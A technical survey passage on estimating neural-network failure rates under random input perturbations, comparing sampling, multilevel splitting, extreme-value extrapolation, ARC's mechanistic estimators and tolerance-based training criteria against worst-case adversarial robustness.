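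The shifted sampler works so well because we already know where the failures are. If a second region of failures lies in the opposite direction from the image, the shifted draws will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will look precise but be too low. We don't need to know a direction in advance if we use multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events, or extrapolate from the largest sampled output changes.

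### Calculating a bound from the weights

PROVEN, which reuses the calculations of worst-case verifiers, avoids sampling error altogether. A verifier such as CROWN can find a linear function that stays at or below the correct label's lead over another label throughout the neighbourhood. For a perturbation δ,

lead at x + δ ≥ g + a₁δ₁ + … + a_dδ_d

In an ℓ∞ neighbourhood, an attacker can change every pixel by ε in the harmful direction and push the right-hand side down to g − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|). Random noise rarely gets all the signs wrong at once. If the changes to the pixels are independent, average zero and stay within the budget, Hoeffding's inequality gives, for g > 0,

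P[ lead ≤ 0 ] ≤ exp( −g² / (2ε²(a₁² + … + a_d²)) )

With 3,072 coefficients of equal size, this would certify a failure rate of at most 0.01% for a budget 13 times as large as the worst-case one. PROVEN achieved a much smaller gain at this level, up to around 75%. One reason is that the linear function must hold over the whole neighbourhood and becomes looser as the neighbourhood grows. The guarantee also depends on the noise being independent between pixels, so a change in lighting that brightens all of them together can cause far more failures than the bound allows.

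In *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (AISTATS 2026), Chernikova, Laber and colleagues calculate probabilities for a class of networks that includes graph convolutional networks. They assume that the node features are uncertain because of noise or limited measurement precision. They start with the moments of the feature distributions, such as the mean and variance, and work out the moments after each layer. The resulting distribution of a node's output gives a probabilistic certificate for the node's label against ℓ2-bounded changes to the features.

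The certificates rely on Taylor and pseudo-Taylor expansions of the activation functions, so their reliability depends on the size of the approximation error. An ordinary Taylor expansion can be inaccurate for ReLU units. If the input to a unit is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1.083. An expansion around the mean gives exactly 1, however many terms we include, because it doesn't capture the corner at zero.

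Calculating a failure probability from moments also requires knowing something about the distribution's shape. If the mean of the correct label's lead is four standard deviations above zero, the failure rate is 0.003% for a normal distribution, but it could be as high as 5.9% for another distribution with the same mean and variance.

### Estimators that outperform sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights more accurately than sampling can with the same computation. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) explain this aim with a scheme for preventing catastrophic outputs. A detector marks each output as catastrophic or not. Training then searches for the distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes most likely, while adjusting the model to make them less likely. Averaging over this harmful distribution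 can close the gap to the worst case, but estimating the average by sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare.

ARC gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Seeing one by sampling takes about 10^18 draws, whereas estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes about 3 million. Most networks will not have such a simple structure, so ARC wants an algorithm that calculates the estimate from a description of the network's structure. That description may be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people.

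Neyman and colleagues' guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any computation with random inputs, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as random sampling. A mechanistic estimator reasons from the structure of the computation. When the group published the conjecture in November 2025, it reported progress on networks with random weights and on two-layer networks with training, but no general method for trained networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) shows how much work remains on trained networks. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 had failed.

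*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., May 2026) gave the first detailed result for neural networks. It studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights, in which every unit in a layer receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. The method tracks cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The method starts from Gaussian inputs and calculates approximate cumulants layer by layer up to the output, without running the network on any input.

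For polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, this method provably reaches a sufficiently small target error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its samples more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

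The results for rare events are the most relevant to failure rates. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit's value exceeds 3, using 5,695 draws for sampling and a similar amount of computation for their cumulant method. When the true probability is well below 1 in 5,695, most sampling runs contain no such values and the others greatly overestimate the probability, so guessing zero has a lower mean squared error than sampling. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695, or about 2 in a million. Plain sampling would need around 6 million draws to do as well.

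The binomial bound from sampling holds for every network, including one that an opponent designed, whereas the theorem of Wu and colleagues limits only the squared error averaged over random choices of weights, so it gives no confidence bound for a particular network. The theorem also covers inputs centred on zero, but estimating a local failure rate requires noise centred on a given input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in its summary of this work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that training can make specific higher-order deviations important, and the algorithm would have to learn which ones to track. ARC also concedes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in actual running time, because it made no serious attempt to optimise them for the hardware.

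ARC has had similar success with some other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several of them, including estimating the share of directions that satisfy a set of random linear inequalities. This share resembles the chance that random noise stays on the safe side of several flat boundaries at once, but the method relies on the inequalities being random.

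The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and invited others to improve on them by any means, including sampling. The first phase used random networks 256 units wide with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, so the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to help cumulant methods compete. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of published entries, the gain from ARC's third-order method drops from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32.

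ARC had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026) that this holds for several problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The conjecture is false in general, as shown by a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found during a collaboration with ARC. The counterexample leaves open the original principle, which requires only that the estimator match sampling.

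## Setting the output threshold to isolate the worst cases

Every estimated failure rate depends on the output threshold σ. Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that adjusting σ can isolate the worst-case examples. If they were right, random sampling with a well-chosen σ would amount to a worst-case test.

For a single input, the local failure rate is the share of perturbations that change the output by more than σ. At σ = 0, this includes every perturbation that changes the output at all. As σ rises, the rate can only fall or stay level, and it reaches zero when σ equals the essential supremum of the output change. Just below that value, the only perturbations still counted are those that do almost the maximum damage, so in this sense raising the threshold does isolate the worst cases.

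The triangular spikes from the counterexample to Lemma 3.2 are 1 high and 0.004 wide at the base. A share 0.002 × (1 − σ) of every neighbourhood therefore exceeds σ:

| σ | Expected vulnerability | Failures expected in 10,000 draws | Worst-case vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 10 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.02% | 2 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.002% | 0.2 | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

As σ approaches the maximum, the expected vulnerability falls by a factor of fifty, but every neighbourhood still contains a failure. If a tester raises σ to 0.99 to isolate the worst cases, about 82% of runs with 10,000 draws will contain no failures.

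In practice the tester doesn't know the maximum output change in the neighbourhood. Setting the threshold σ to the largest change in the sample isolates only the worst of the perturbations drawn, which may be far from the worst in the neighbourhood. Changing σ reclassifies the sampled perturbations but can't reveal any that weren't sampled.

The largest possible output change also differs between inputs. Suppose it is 0.3 for one input and 0.9 for another. With σ = 0.85, only the second input can fail. Lowering σ to 0.25 lets the first input fail too, but the count for the second then includes many perturbations whose output changes are far below 0.9. One could give each input its own σ, such as the 99th percentile of its sampled output changes. But then about 1% of perturbations fail for every input, so every network with continuously varying outputs has an expected vulnerability of about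 1%, however fragile it is.

If the output is a label, adjusting the threshold σ cannot isolate the worst cases. Every change of label changes the output by the same amount, √2, so the failure rate is constant for all σ below √2 and zero for σ at or above √2.

### What σ should measure

The choice of output matters at least as much as the value of σ. For graph classification, Abbahaddou and colleagues apply σ to the softmax output. Softmax raises e to the power of each of the network's scores, then divides the results by their sum, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. With two labels, the leading label gets 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is its score minus the other label's score.

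Suppose we count a failure when this number changes by more than σ = 0.1:

| Lead before | Lead after | Softmax change | Does the label change? | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| 6 | 1 | 0.27 | no | yes |
| 40 | 20 | 0.000000002 | no | no |

The first row is a missed error and the second is a false alarm. Lowering σ to 0.04 would catch the missed error but would also flag many more harmless changes. In the third row, the perturbation halves the lead but barely changes the softmax value. In single precision, both values round to exactly 1, so neither a sampler nor a gradient search can rank this perturbation above one that does nothing. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use the raw scores for this reason in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They point out that attackers broke defensive distillation, a well-known defence, by attacking the scores instead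 of the saturated softmax values.

For a classifier, the lead is usually the best thing to measure. Webb uses the highest wrong label's score minus the original label's score, which is negative while the label is unchanged and reaches zero when the label is about to change. The threshold is therefore zero for every input and needs no tuning. To express this as an output change, we measure how far the lead drops and set σ to the input's initial lead. Unlike with a fixed σ, scaling down all the scores then doesn't make the network look more robust.

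A network that predicts a quantity has no class label that could change, so σ should be the largest error that the application can tolerate. The people who use the prediction should decide how large that is.

For node classification, Abbahaddou and colleagues let σ be the number of nodes whose labels an attacker has to change. This makes sense if the harm depends on the total number of wrong nodes, as it might when someone uses the predictions to compile statistics. But the threshold can be too low or too high. Suppose 100 of Cora's 2,708 nodes are borderline, and random noise flips each of them independently with a probability of 5%. If a single flip counts as a failure, 99.4% of draws fail, although a typical draw flips only about five nodes. If failure requires more than 27 flips, or about 1% of the nodes, an attack that changes only one chosen node doesn't count as a failure. Nettack,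 one of the attacks in the same paper, targets individual nodes in this way. Against such an attacker, each node's lead should be measured separately.

Counts also make the worst case harder to find, because they change only in whole steps. A perturbation that almost flips a node gets the same count as one that doesn't affect the node.

### How far the best of many draws gets

A tester who cannot find the maximum might settle for the top share ρ of output changes. The probability that n independent draws all miss this share is (1 − ρ)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, we need

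n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ρ)

The formula gives 299 draws for the top 1% and about 3 million for the top millionth. It holds for any network and any number of dimensions, but it is less useful than that generality suggests.

A perturbation's rank depends on how many others it beats, so a high-ranking one may do little damage. In the spike example, 99.8% of perturbations leave the output unchanged, so there is a 55% chance that none of 299 draws changes it. Those draws would still have reached the top 1%, because the 99th percentile of the output change is zero.

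The spikes are an artificial case, but the same thing happens with about the simplest network possible. Let the network add up the 3,072 pixel values of a 32-by-32 colour image, giving each the same weight a, and let the neighbourhood be an ℓ∞ box. The worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the same direction, for an output change of

3,072 × aε

A random perturbation moves each pixel by an independent amount between −ε and ε, which has a variance of ε²/3. Most of these movements cancel. The standard deviation of the output change is

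aε × √(3,072/3) = 32 × aε

The worst case is therefore 96 standard deviations from zero. The sum of so many independent terms is very nearly normal. The most extreme of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4 standard deviations from the mean in either direction, which is about 4% of the maximum here.

If the tester now raises σ until only one of the 10,000 draws exceeds it, σ will be about 4% of the true maximum, and the perturbation isolated this way will be one of the milder ones an attacker could choose. More sampling hardly helps, because the probability that a draw reaches even half the maximum is about 10^−547. A gradient search reaches the maximum in one step, because the gradient gives the harmful direction for every pixel at once.

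### Raising the threshold in stages

Multilevel splitting is a way to reach much rarer perturbations without gradients. It dates from 1951, and Webb adapted it to neural networks. It replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones, by raising the threshold a little at a time:

1. Draw N perturbations from the neighbourhood and compute each one's score, which is the highest wrong label's score minus the original label's.
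2. Set the level at the score that the top tenth of the points reach, or at zero if that is lower.
3. Record the fraction of points at or above the level. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are N points again.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, refusing any step that leaves the neighbourhood or falls below the level.
5. Go back to step 2 with the moved points, and stop when the level reaches zero. The product of the recorded fractions is the estimated failure rate.

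If six levels each keep 10% of the points and 40% of the remaining ones then reach zero, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. Step 4 improves on simply raising σ over a fixed sample because the moves find perturbations that the first sample did not contain. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of one over the failure probability, so making failures ten times rarer adds one level, whereas plain sampling would need ten times as many draws.

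If the neighbourhood contains no failures, the level keeps rising but never reaches zero. Webb therefore reports a failure rate of zero once the product falls below a set minimum.

Webb's first test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide, along with 500 properties that a formal verifier could prove or disprove. The verifier found that 172 were violated. Multilevel splitting, with 10,000 points and 1,000 moves per level, found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The method also ran on an image network with about 2 million parameters, where it agreed with plain sampling at the budgets where plain sampling was still feasible.

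In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turned splitting into a test with a stated error probability. Their version, called Last Particle, discards only the lowest-scoring point at each step and replaces it with a moved copy of a survivor. The user picks a critical failure rate, and the network passes if the lowest-scoring point is still not a failure after a set number of steps, even if another point already is one. With two points and a critical rate of 10^−30, 167 steps limit the chance of wrongly passing a network with a higher failure rate to 1%. In a typical run, that many steps would reduce the remaining share to about 10^−36, which leaves a margin for runs in which it shrinks more slowly. They estimate that Last Particle needs about 10,000 times fewer network evaluations than Webb's usual settings.

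The guarantee assumes that each replacement is independent of the other points. The random moves achieve this only as their number goes to infinity, and the experiments used 20 to 40.

They tested critical rates of 10^−50 on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, 10^−35 on handwritten digits and 10^−15 on ImageNet. These rates sound absurdly small, but high-dimensional neighbourhoods contain large regions with tiny shares. The last column below gives the width, relative to the neighbourhood, of a box-shaped region with exactly the critical share:

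| Networks | Inputs | Critical rate | Width of a region with this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10^−50 | one ten-billionth |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10^−35 | 90% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 10^−15 | 99.98% |

With five inputs, a pass at 10^−50 comes close to ruling out all but a tiny failure region. On ImageNet, a network could pass even if it fails throughout a box 99.98% as wide as the neighbourhood in every dimension. Webb's floor in one experiment on digits was e^−250, or about 10^−109. A region half as wide as the neighbourhood in each of 784 dimensions is far below that floor, since it makes up only 10^−236 of the neighbourhood. In the network with equal weights, a perfect splitting run with Webb's floor would reach about 23% of the maximum output change, which is far better than 4% but well short of what the single gradient step achieves.

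Last Particle made mistakes even on the five-dimensional ACAS Xu cases. It passed all 107 that a formal verifier had certified, but also nine that the verifier had rejected. Tit and colleagues count these nine as false positives and attribute them to a critical rate that was still too high. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a pass is correct.

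A safe input always passes, so the share of inputs that pass is an upper bound on the share that are safe. On digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, 85% of images passed Last Particle and a verifier proved 22% safe. Between 15% and 78% of these images were therefore vulnerable in the worst case.

### Failures that splitting misses

The method can find a very rare failure by climbing a long slope to it, but it has more trouble with a failure that is cut off from the slopes it climbs. Suppose the output change forms a broad hill with a height of 0.45 and, elsewhere in the neighbourhood, a spike with a height of 1 whose base takes up one two-millionth of the space. With σ = 0.5, only the spike contains failures. A first sample of 10,000 draws misses it 99.5% of the time. The top tenth of the points are then all on the hill, and so are their copies. As the level rises, the points crowd towards the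 top of the hill. They can't reach the spike, because every route to it passes through ground below the level, where points aren't allowed to move. The product shrinks until it hits the floor, and the method returns a failure rate of zero.

Webb acknowledges that the method may miss counterexamples in a set whose probability is below the floor or zero, and that it may be the wrong tool when there is an effective adversary.

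Using too few moves per level causes a similar error in ordinary networks, because the copies stay bunched around a few survivors. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, found that Webb's method tends to underestimate the failure rate for this reason. On one digit image, the method's average estimate approached the reference value only with at least 500 moves per level. On a ResNet18 network for ImageNet, it returned zero even with many points and moves, although other methods found failures.

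They fix this by using the gradient in the moves. A hard cut-off at the current level has no gradient to follow, so they replace it with a weight of e^(−βV), where V is the original label's remaining lead and β rises in stages. At β = 0, all points in the original sample count equally. As β grows, the weight concentrates on points with little lead left, until only failures keep any weight. Moves that follow the gradient of V reached the reference value on the same digit image with 10 moves per stage.

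Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, run an adversarial attack first and then concentrate the sampling around what it finds. Searching for the worst case thus helps estimate an average, because it supplies the direction that importance sampling would otherwise require in advance. Tit and Furon acknowledge that the result depends on the attack working and that the method cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet's.

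None of this is necessary to estimate the expected vulnerability of a whole data set. Wang and colleagues observed in 2019 that a few fragile inputs usually dominate that average, so large relative errors on the very robust inputs hardly affect it. They found that one random perturbation per input often gave an accurate enough estimate.

### Extrapolating from the largest sampled values

One can also try to predict the maximum from the largest values in a sample, instead of climbing towards it. The best-known method of this kind is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). A July 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still features CLEVER in its discussion of extreme value theory.

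CLEVER estimates the distance from an input to the nearest failure. If the original label's score leads by g and the lead changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than g/Λ can change the label. The method needs Λ only near the input, where it equals the largest size of the lead's gradient. This size is the gradient's ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for an ℓ∞ budget.

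To estimate the largest gradient, Weng and colleagues draw 1,024 random points around the input, compute the size of the gradient at each and keep only the highest value. They repeat this 500 times. Extreme value theory says that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can only approach one of three types of distribution, if it approaches any. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end u:

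P[ maximum ≤ y ] = exp( −((u − y)/b)^k ), for y below u

They fit the location u, scale b and shape k to the 500 maxima and estimate Λ by u. The CLEVER score is g/u, capped at the radius of the sampled ball.

A true lower bound can never exceed the length of a successful attack. On two of three ImageNet networks, the CLEVER score stayed below the attack's length for at least 96% of images. On the third, Inception-v3, it exceeded the attack's length for up to 25% of images, though Weng and colleagues say the excess was small. The score can therefore still be useful as a rough estimate of the distance, but not as a guarantee.

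Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his example, a staircase function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before the image reaches a fragile network. The rounded image looks the same and the network is as fragile as before, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore treats the network as a constant function and gives it a very high score. A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory doesn't cover it, but Goodfellow gets around this by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance that any sampled point lands on one as small as we like.

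Weng and colleagues reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is for designers who know how their own network works. Such a designer can compute the gradient as if the rounding step left the image unchanged, a trick taken from the literature on attacks. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. With the second most likely label as the target, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust. This solves the rounding problem once someone has noticed it. It doesn't resolve Goodfellow's more general complaint that the method fails silently, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients are uninformative.

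The statistical fit doesn't remove it either. Weng and colleagues tested whether their maxima followed a reverse Weibull distribution, and for close to 100% of images they could not reject that hypothesis. But such a test only covers the range in which the samples lie, while u depends on the distribution beyond that range.

The network with equal weights has the same gradient at every point, so a single gradient gives the exact value of Λ and hence the exact worst case. Sampled output changes, however, contain almost no information about where the maximum is, so they are a poor basis for extrapolation. The worst perturbation is a corner of the box, and the share of the box where the output change is within a small distance d of the maximum is proportional to d^3,072, so the correct curve has k = 3,072. Over any range that we could sample, a curve with such a large k is practically indistinguishable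 from one with no upper end.

Extrapolation is more reliable when the goal is to predict the largest value in a bigger sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may behave well in a test with thousands of queries and still do something dangerous once it handles billions. The researchers estimated the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast the behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

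Such a forecast applies to more draws from the same distribution. In the network with equal weights, going from 10,000 draws to 10 million raises the typical maximum from about 4.0 to 5.4 standard deviations. A good forecast would predict this increase and give the right number for ordinary use on a larger scale, but an opponent who searches would still reach 96 standard deviations.

### Comparing the sampled maximum with a searched one

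A tester who has already drawn random perturbations can check at little extra cost how far they fall short of the worst case:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the metric, the budget ε and the failure threshold. For a classifier, use the raw scores and count a failure when a wrong label draws level or goes ahead.
2. Draw 10,000 perturbations, record every score, and keep the ten highest-scoring points.
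3. Run a gradient search such as PGD from those ten points and from ten new random ones. Keep the search inside the same neighbourhood and the same range of valid pixel values as the sampler.
4. Record the highest score along each search, and compare these with the highest score in the sample.

The comparison is meaningful only if the search and the sampler use the same perturbation budget and the same metric. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners of an ℓ∞ box with budget ε are at an ℓ2 distance of about 55ε from its center, so a search in the box would beat a sampler in the ℓ2 ball with the same ε simply because it can reach larger perturbations.

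The search often ends far above the sampled maximum. In the network with equal weights, for example, it goes from 4 standard deviations to 96. If the search crosses the failure threshold, the input counts towards the worst-case vulnerability, however many random draws stayed below the threshold. The sampled failure rate is still a correct estimate of the average case, so the results should include both figures. If the search stops short of the threshold, the gap still shows that the sampled maximum was no guide to the worst case.

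If the sample already contains failures, we know before searching that the network is not robust at that input. Searching can still show how much worse the failures get, which matters if the output is a quantity such as a dose.

Suppose instead that the search barely improves on the sample, and both stay well below the threshold. The output may really be that flat, or the gradient may be useless, as it is with Goodfellow's staircase. *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls the second problem obfuscated gradients and identifies it as a common reason why defences appear robust to optimised attacks. Its warning signs include an attack that sometimes fails even with unlimited perturbations, and one that doesn't succeed more often when larger perturbations are allowed. In either case, the attack is at fault. The tester can then compute gradients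 as if the rounding step were absent, or run multilevel splitting, which uses no gradients.

Another sign on the same list is that random draws find failures where the gradient search finds none. This shows up in the searches from random points, because searches that start from the best samples count those samples and so cannot score lower than them. This is a reason to keep both kinds of start.

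The spikes are also a reason to keep both kinds of starting point. About 20 of 10,000 draws land on the slope of a spike, and a search that starts from one of them can climb to the full height of 1. Ten new random points have only a 2% chance of including one on a slope, and the gradient is zero everywhere else. If searches from the best samples reach much higher values than searches from the random points, the damaging regions are probably small or scattered, and a larger sample may well find a higher one.

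If all twenty searches end at about the same score, that is decent evidence that they have found the maximum, as it was for Mądry and colleagues with their many restarts. The score is still only a lower bound on the worst output change, and an upper bound requires a verifier or a Lipschitz constant.

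## Tolerating a small share of failures instead of none

Proving that an input's neighbourhood contains no failures is often infeasible, and some researchers think it is more than most applications need. They prefer criteria between the average and worst case, which allow the network to fail on a small share of the perturbations around each input. The tolerance ρ that Robey and colleagues use for training is the best-known example.

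### The ρ-essential supremum

Training needs a criterion for losses as well as for right and wrong labels. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a perturbed input. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. For a single input, the ρ-essential supremum is the smallest u for which

P[ loss > u ] ≤ ρ

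Suppose a neighbourhood contains ten equally likely perturbations with these losses:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 4.0

With ρ = 0.05 we cannot ignore any perturbations, so the ρ-essential supremum is 4.0. With ρ = 0.1 we may ignore one, and it drops to 0.9. With ρ = 0.2 we may ignore two, and it drops to 0.5.

At ρ = 0, the losses above u must have probability zero, so u is the essential supremum, which is 4.0 here.

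When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the correct one, the ρ-essential supremum is 1 if the local failure rate exceeds ρ and 0 otherwise. Its average over inputs is therefore the fraction of inputs whose local failure rate exceeds ρ, which is T(ρ) with failures judged against the correct label.

Setting ρ = 1/2 gives the plain average only when the mean and median of the losses coincide. Robey and colleagues say a symmetric noise distribution is enough, because its own mean and median coincide, but those of the losses can still differ. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is its square, the median loss is 1/4 and the mean is 1/3.

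### L^q norms and tilted losses

Two earlier proposals also lie between the average and the worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) use L^q norms, where q is an exponent. To keep q(x) for the local failure rate, call the exponent s:

( E[ loss^s ] )^(1/s)

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) use a tilted loss with a parameter t:

(1/t) × ln E[ e^(t × loss) ]

Both give the plain average at one end (s = 1, or t close to 0) and approach the essential supremum as the parameter grows. For the ten losses above, which average 0.70, the values are:

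| Value of s or t | L^s norm | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 3.77 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 3.98 |

The parameter ρ is easier to interpret than s or t, because ρ = 0.01 means that 1% of perturbations may fail. Choosing s = 10 sets no such limit. If the loss is 0 or 1, the norm is the local failure rate to the power 1/s, so at s = 10 a failure rate of 0.1% scores 0.50 and a rate of 10% scores 0.79. The tilt also depends on the units of the loss, since multiplying every loss by ten changes the weighting in the same way as multiplying t by ten.

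Large values of s and t also make training harder. If the sampled perturbations don't include the one with loss 4.0, the estimated norm at s = 10 drops from 3.18 to about 0.72. According to Robey and colleagues, the norm takes too much computation to evaluate during training, and the gradients of the tilted loss become unstable when t is large.

### Conditional value at risk

The ρ-essential supremum is easier to interpret but awkward to minimise. With ρ = 0.1 in the example, it stays at 0.9 whether the largest loss is 4 or 400. Robey and colleagues therefore replace it with a measure from finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations.

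| Tolerance ρ | ρ-essential supremum | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.22 |

We can calculate CVaR without sorting the losses, by minimising over a cut-off α:

CVaR = min over α of ( α + E[ max(loss − α, 0) ] / ρ )

This is never below the ρ-essential supremum u. If the cut-off α is at least u, the expression in brackets is too. At least a share ρ of the losses must be u or higher, because otherwise a smaller u would have met the definition. If α is below u, each of these losses exceeds α by at least u − α, so the expectation is at least ρ(u − α). Dividing by ρ and adding α gives at least u.

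Robey and colleagues state that the ρ-essential supremum and CVaR are equal at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. This holds at ρ = 0 if we take CVaR to be its limit there. It fails at ρ = 1, where the ρ-essential supremum, as the paper defines it, is the lowest loss (0.1 here) and CVaR is the mean (0.7).

For losses of 0 and 1, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, prove that CVaR has a simple form:

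CVaR = min( q(x)/ρ, 1 )

This bound is tighter than Markov's inequality, which bounds T(ρ) by the average of q(x)/ρ without the cap at 1. In the five-input example, T(0.01) is 40%, the average CVaR at ρ = 0.01 is 42%, and Markov's inequality gives 400%.

### The training algorithm, and why small tolerances are difficult

The algorithm of Robey and colleagues keeps a cut-off α for each input in a small batch and alternates between adjusting the cut-offs and adjusting the network:

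1. Draw M random perturbations of each input and compute their losses.
2. Find the share of these losses at or above α. Lower α by a step size times (1 − share/ρ), which raises it if the share is larger than ρ.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times with fresh draws, so that α moves towards the loss that only a share ρ of perturbations exceed.
4. Update the network's weights to reduce the average of max(loss − α, 0)/ρ. Perturbations with losses below α have no effect on this update.
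5. Move on to the next batch.

Optimizing α is a convex problem, so any local minimum is a global minimum. It also needs only the loss values, whereas each step of PGD needs a gradient with respect to the input.

The paper uses M = 20 and a step size of 1 for α, which is coarse when ρ is small. With ρ = 0.01, the cut-off falls by 1 if none of the 20 losses reaches α. If one does, the share is 5%, five times ρ, and the cut-off rises by 4. With steps this large and only an 18% chance that 20 draws include any perturbation from the worst 1%, the cut-off can hardly settle.

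Robey and colleagues found that training with larger values of ρ tended to produce networks with better probabilistic robustness, and they suspect that instability at small values is the reason. They tried values up to 4, although ρ no longer represents a share when it is above 1. At those values, the cut-off falls at every step, and once it is below all the losses, the method trains on the plain average over noise.

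### The break at ρ = 0

Robey and colleagues also make a theoretical case for tolerating failures. Their Proposition 4.1 considers two Gaussian classes, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball whose radius ε is smaller than the length of μ, and the classifier's decision boundary is a hyperplane.

A point counts as robust if it lies on the correct side of the plane and the plane cuts off at most a share ρ of its neighbourhood. By the spherical cap formula, a robust point must be at least a distance v from the plane, where v is about ε × Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d for positive ρ and exactly ε for ρ = 0. The best plane is the ordinary best classifier for the two classes after each centre is moved v closer to the origin.

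Suppose that the classes are equally common, μ has length 2 and ε = 1. An ordinary classifier then has an error rate of Φ(−2) = 2.3%, and the share of points that miss the robustness criterion is Φ(v − 2):

| Dimensions d | ρ = 1% | ρ = one in a million | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 784 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 15.9% |
| 3,072 | 2.5% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| 150,528 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

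The excess over 2.3% shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed positive ρ, but does not shrink at ρ = 0. The same contrast appears in the paper's analysis of linear regression.

Every figure in the table belongs to the same classifier, because when the classes are equally common, the best plane lies halfway between the centres whatever ρ is. The figures differ only in how the classifier is scored, so they don't measure the accuracy lost through robust training. When one class is more common than the other, the best plane depends on ρ. If one class makes up 10% of the data, the best plane for ρ = 0 raises the error on unperturbed points from 1.2% to 1.9%, while the best plane for ρ = 1% in 3,072 dimensions leaves it at 1.2%.

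Robustness that tolerates a small share of failures is easier to achieve in high dimensions because the decision boundary can be very close to the input. In 3,072 dimensions, the cap formula above puts a flat boundary at only about 4% of the budget from the input for a failure rate of 1%, and at about 9% for a rate of one in a million.

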